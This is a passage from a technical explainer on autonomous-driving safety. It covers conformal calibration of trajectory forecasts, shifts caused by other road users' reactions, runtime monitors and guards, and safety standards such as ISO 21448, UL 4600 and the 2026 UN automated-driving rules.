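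The 95% is also an average over the sets of recordings that a developer might have collected. With 99 errors, about one set in 20 gives a region that contains less than 91% of future paths. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) demonstrates this with a program that classifies photographs. With 1,000 past cases and a 90% target, coverage averaged 90.1%, but only 54.7% of the sets reached the target. Using a slightly larger past error as the cutoff corrects this.

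Average coverage can also hide dangerous situations. If coverage is 99% in straight driving, which makes up 90% of cases, and 59% in turns, which make up the other 10%, the average is still 95%. *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) therefore reports coverage separately for lane changes, intersections, roundabouts and normal driving.

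The method works as intended when test traffic resembles the calibration data. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reports that coverage of highway forecasts closely matched a 95% target after calibration. But the regions can be too large to use. In the nuScenes test from *A Unified Perspective*, they grew from about 1 m at half a second ahead to about 27 m at six seconds, which is wider than most streets.

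### Calibrating the chosen path

A planner needs to know how close its own path will come to others, and a region around each road user answers this only indirectly. Chang and Ahmed (2026), in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, calibrate that clearance directly. They let the planner choose a path and record the smallest clearance it expects over the next 4 seconds. They then compare this with the clearance calculated from how others moved. Past overestimates determine a correction $\hat q$, and the certified clearance for a new path is

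$$\hat c=\hat m-\hat q,$$

where $\hat m$ is the clearance expected when the vehicle plans.

The test used 300 nuPlan driving sessions and PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner that did well in the simulator tests. With a single forecast for each road user, the correction was 1.43 m, and 68.7% of paths were certified not to overlap another vehicle. When the software instead averaged the worst of several sampled forecasts, the correction fell to 0.03 m and the share of certified paths rose to 87.3%. The certified clearance held in 93.3% to 96.7% of test cases, depending on the version, against a target of 90%.

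A better treatment of uncertainty therefore made the certificates more useful, while calibration kept them valid. But a 90% guarantee is weak for a safety check, even though a vehicle can have less clearance than certified without colliding. The guarantee also applies to all cases together, including those without a certificate, so if only 20% of paths received certificates, up to half of those could be wrong without breaking it.

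Chang and Ahmed assume that developers fix the whole planning procedure before calibrating it, and that future drives resemble the calibration drives. A software update can break the first assumption, and driving in a new city can break the second. The comparison with recorded movements also doesn't account for how other road users would have reacted to the chosen path.

### Changed conditions and reacting road users

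Developers can enlarge a conformal region to allow for a limited distribution shift. *A Unified Perspective* allows a share $\rho$ of cases to change arbitrarily and errors in the rest to grow by at most $\eta$. For a 95% target with $\rho=2\%$ and $\eta=0.3$ m, a developer with plenty of data would take the error bound that covers 97% of past cases and add 0.3 m. If 5% or more of cases could change arbitrarily, no finite region could guarantee 95% coverage.

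These corrections work only if the developer has allowed for a large enough shift. In the paper's test on photographs with added noise, ordinary conformal coverage fell from 87% at the mildest level to 50% at the most severe. The best practical correction maintained its guaranteed coverage at the two mildest levels, then gradually lost it. *When Environments Shift* (2026) instead uses a generative model to produce data for the changed environment, then enlarges the regions to allow for the model's errors. It reports valid safety coverage in a simulator under several kinds of shift.

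The vehicle's own plan can also cause the shift. A developer might calibrate on pedestrians who met a slow, cautious car, find that the prediction errors were small, and let the car pass closer or faster. Pedestrians then react differently, so the earlier error measurements no longer apply. Recalibrating changes the car's behaviour again, which again changes how pedestrians react.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues break this circle by changing the car's plan in small steps. They start with a margin known to be safe, observe how people behave, and calculate the next margin with an allowance for how much people might react to the change. Let $r_j$ be the current margin, $q_j$ the margin that the new observations support, and $\kappa$ the number of metres by which errors could grow for each metre of change in the margin. If the observations support a smaller margin, the next one is

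$$r_{j+1}=\frac{q_j+\kappa r_j}{1+\kappa}.$$

With a current margin of 2 m, observations that support a margin of 1 m, and $\kappa=0.25$, the next margin is 1.2 m. The extra 0.2 m covers the largest reaction to the 0.8 m reduction.

In a simulation of a car and a pedestrian, the margin settled near 0.78 m and the region met the 90% target for containing the pedestrian's path. Calibrating only once gave a smaller margin, about 0.54 m, and the region then almost never contained the whole path. The test was severe because the forecaster, by design, did not account for the pedestrian moving away from the car. In a second simulation, with drones, every method avoided collisions, probably because the other drones had also learned to avoid them.

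The method needs a limit on how strongly people react to a small change, and such a limit may not exist on the road. A slight increase in the car's speed could make a pedestrian wait instead of crossing, which changes his position by several metres. The first margin also has to be safe before anyone has observed how people react to it.

In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) recalibrated repeatedly without calculating such an allowance at each step. They simulated three vehicles that reacted to one another and aimed for at most 10% of positions to fall outside the regions.

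| Method | Positions outside the region | Runs with a collision | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regions | not applicable | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| One calibration | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Repeated calibration | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| Repeated calibration and retraining | 7.1% | 0% | 97.0% |

Even the regions that missed far more positions than their target allowed prevented most collisions. In a test with two vehicles, a single calibration instead produced regions so large that the vehicle sometimes got stuck. They missed only 0.3% of positions, against a target of 15%. Reactions from others can therefore make a margin either too small or too large.

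When Binny and Dixit ran repeated calibration for longer with three vehicles, the regions it produced began changing again, like the forecasts in the earlier retraining example that never settled. Their proof that the process converges assumes that people react only moderately to each change, and even then it guarantees safety only once the process has settled.

*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that other repairs also differ in what they guarantee. One reweights old data to match the new behaviour. Another adjusts the regions during use but guarantees only the average miss rate over a long period, so a vehicle could miss often on rainy evenings and still meet the guarantee by missing less often in good weather. The paper's own method guarantees coverage after each update, again using a limit on how much each update can change the errors.

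### Monitors for unfamiliar situations

A monitor checks for signs that the forecaster is in a situation it cannot handle. One simple design compares the forecast from a second ago with what happened, and raises an alarm if the error is unusually large. Developers can use past errors to set the false-alarm rate. If the threshold is the largest of 99 past errors, about 1% of familiar cases will exceed it. One independent check per second would then produce about 36 false alarms an hour. Reducing them to one an hour would require at least 3,599 past errors.

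The detection rate is harder to establish because it depends on situations missing from the data. Developers can, for example, train a forecaster on data without roundabouts and count how often the monitor flags one, but the result does not show whether the monitor would flag a pickup being towed backwards.

Even if the monitor is good, most of its alarms may be false when unfamiliar situations are rare. Suppose it detects 90% of unfamiliar situations and raises a false alarm in only 0.1% of familiar ones. If one check in 100,000 involves an unfamiliar situation, a million checks will produce nine correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Slowing down slightly after each alarm might be acceptable, but emergency braking would not be.

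In the earlier test on crossing traffic, the emergency brake missed about a quarter of avoidable collisions and gave false alarms in about 1% of harmless trials, even though it only had to detect a vehicle on a collision course. That is a much better defined problem than detecting anything unfamiliar.

Bloomfield and Rushby propose building the monitor into perception. The software uses its local model to predict what the sensors will detect next. Small prediction errors lead to small corrections, while a large error, or "surprise", triggers slower and more careful reasoning. If a car ahead suddenly disappears, for example, one possible explanation is that an undetected white truck is hiding it, so the system might look for the truck and change lanes as a precaution. Bloomfield and Rushby expect this design to justify only modest confidence.

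A monitor that reacts only after a forecast fails leaves less time for braking. It may also miss an overconfident forecast in an ordinary situation, such as the one before Zoox's crash with a creeping car. The fallback has to suit the situation, since a vehicle halfway through a left turn cannot safely stop just because its forecast has become uncertain.

### Guards and their view of the road

Bloomfield and Rushby propose trusting learned components as little as possible and using runtime guards to check their actions. Engineers can build a guard from conventional software, which they understand well enough to make a strong case for its safety. A drone's guard, for example, might use an ordinary navigation system to keep the drone inside a permitted area even when the learned software makes mistakes.

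A guard for a car can use written rules such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety to predict how other road users might move, so it can override an action based on a bad learned forecast. But it also needs their positions. If these come from the vehicle's learned perception software, the guard will miss any pedestrian the software missed. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that this dependence prevents strong assurance, however carefully engineers have checked the guard itself. The table summarises the main arrangements they consider.

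| Protection | Source of the guard's local model | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | Not assured |
| Backup guard | Its own conventional sensing | Assured, but interventions may be crude |
| Action guard | The main learned perception | Not assurable |
| Action guard with a separate local model | A second, different learned perception system | Not assurable |
| Action guard with a combined local model | Two different learned perception systems | Weakly assured |
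| Action guard with a combined local model, plus backup guard | Learned perception for the first, conventional sensing for the second | Assured, with fewer crude interventions |

The backup guard avoids learned perception, but it can do much less than the main system. It might detect an obstacle ahead and brake without knowing what the obstacle is. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic emergency braking on ordinary cars helped somewhat with rear-end collisions but not at all with sideways collisions at intersections. A left turn across traffic therefore needs a more capable guard than these braking systems.

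Protections can conflict. For example, the main system might recognise a cardboard box and plan to drive over it, while the backup guard detects only an obstruction and brakes hard. An intermediate safety system could change lanes early as a precaution. Engineers have to design all the layers together, or the main system will keep choosing actions that trigger the guard.

Bloomfield and Rushby model their approach on the protection of nuclear power stations, where one system controls normal operation, another keeps the plant within safe limits, and a simple shutdown system intervenes if both fail. In a car, a second learned system could prevent most emergencies, so that the crude backup rarely has to act. Only the backup would need strong assurance, though it would have to handle every hazard that reached it. They also suggest several specialised backups, such as one for slow traffic and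 one for highways, with an assured detector to choose between them.

Using two learned systems gives less protection than one would expect from multiplying their failure rates. If each fails once in 10,000 cases and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million. But if 10% of each system's failures happen in scenes so difficult that the other fails too, both fail together once in 100,000 cases, a thousand times more often. Different sensors and training data should reduce this overlap, but ordinary testing cannot establish how independent such rare failures are.

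Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely more on independence between subsystems. They aim for at most one fatality per billion hours and argue that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving is enough to validate their design's sensing, partly because separate subsystems detect each object. If two independent subsystems each made a dangerous error about once in 30,000 hours, both would do so in the same hour about once in a billion hours. A shared weakness, such as an unusual object that both subsystems misread, would make these joint errors far more frequent.

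### The case for assuring the learned parts

The opposing approach tries to justify trust in the learned components themselves. Developers identify hazards, write requirements for the training data, test the trained network on difficult cases and monitor it in use. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI safety in road vehicles published in December 2024, takes this approach. It covers the data, development, testing and operation of AI components, and developers who follow it write an argument connecting the evidence to the safety requirements. For a forecaster, they might have to show that the logs include enough cyclists riding against traffic and that the forecaster's probabilities are calibrated for those cyclists.

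Waymo's safety-case approach, published in 2023, combines this kind of evidence with evidence about the whole vehicle. Its main claim is that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The company considers hazards from the system's hardware and software design, its driving behaviour, and the running of the service. It then sets criteria that the evidence must meet before deployment. The criteria cover several methods, including simulation and road data, because no single test covers every hazard. Waymo also uses a runtime guard, so its approach does not rely only on the learned parts.

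Bloomfield and Rushby accept that these methods are good practice, and describe a range of possible designs between the two approaches. They object that no strong method guarantees that a network will handle cases that are only similar to its training examples. Some techniques can prove that small changes in sensor data will not alter a network's result, but they work only for relatively simple networks. Bloomfield and Rushby also doubt the quality of training data labelled by other AI systems. Waymo's small comparison of automatic and human labels, described earlier, only partly addresses that doubt.

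Much of the disagreement depends on how safe the vehicle has to be. Human driving causes 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, or about 0.4 per million hours at an average of 30 mph. Bloomfield and Rushby apply a standard on the order of one in a billion for fatal accidents, as in aviation. Waymo's crash record supports a claim of fewer injuries than human drivers cause, but no fleet could drive enough to demonstrate the stricter death rate. A developer who accepts the human rate as a minimum can therefore rely much more on testing than one who has to meet the aviation standard.

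Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe another weakness of testing in simulation. A simulator may give the right accident rate for the old driving policy but not for a new one. If the new policy occasionally makes a strange movement that confuses human drivers, and the simulated drivers do not react as people would, the simulator can miss the resulting crashes. A simulator's agreement with past road results is therefore weaker evidence of its accuracy after an update that changes how the vehicle negotiates with other drivers.

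Guards have limits that only better learned components can address. A guard can stop the vehicle from pulling out when a car is too close, but it cannot predict whether a driver is likely to make room in a queue. If developers use strict limits in place of that prediction, the vehicle may block traffic. There is therefore a stronger case for using both guards and learned components, with separate evidence for what each contributes.

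### What the standards require

ISO 26262, the established standard for electronic systems in cars, deals with hardware failures and software faults. A vehicle can meet it and still make a dangerous decision because its forecaster predicts wrongly. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such hazards, which arise even when nothing has malfunctioned. Developers have to look for conditions that trigger them, such as an oncoming car that goes straight on from a right-turn lane. They must also reduce the risk from known dangerous scenarios and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard does not remove the problem of rare situations that Koopman described, because nobody can count the scenarios that remain unknown.

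UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, asks developers for a safety case and for measurements, called safety performance indicators, that test it during use. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a vehicle that should stay at least a metre from pedestrians. If one vehicle often comes closer, its sensors may be dirty. If the whole fleet does, the design or the safety case may be wrong. Developers can investigate these violations before anyone is hurt.

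Developers could use a similar indicator to check forecasts while vehicles are in use. If road users fell outside their 95% prediction regions much more than 5% of the time, the safety case would need correcting even if no vehicle had crashed. Developers would need separate counts for turns, pedestrians and bad weather.

ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 are voluntary unless a regulator or contract requires them. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulation adopted international rules for automated driving based on similar ideas, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The January draft of these rules relied on a safety case instead of a single performance threshold, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

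The proposal also requires manufacturers to run a safety management system, test virtually, on tracks and on real roads, and monitor vehicles after deployment, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A manufacturer whose vehicle depends on forecasts therefore has to include the risk of wrong forecasts in its safety argument. Draft guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs covers normal, critical and failure situations and the credibility of simulations. A convincing simulation of a merge would need evidence that simulated drivers refuse to make room about as often as real drivers do.

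The UN adopted two versions of the rules. One is a UN Regulation, for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Such regulations normally take effect at least six months after the UN notifies those countries, which would put this one in early 2027. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which does not change US law by itself, though the United States can base its own rules on it. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, welcomes the rules in its statement *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, but calls them the start of a developing framework and not a definitive validation of the technology.
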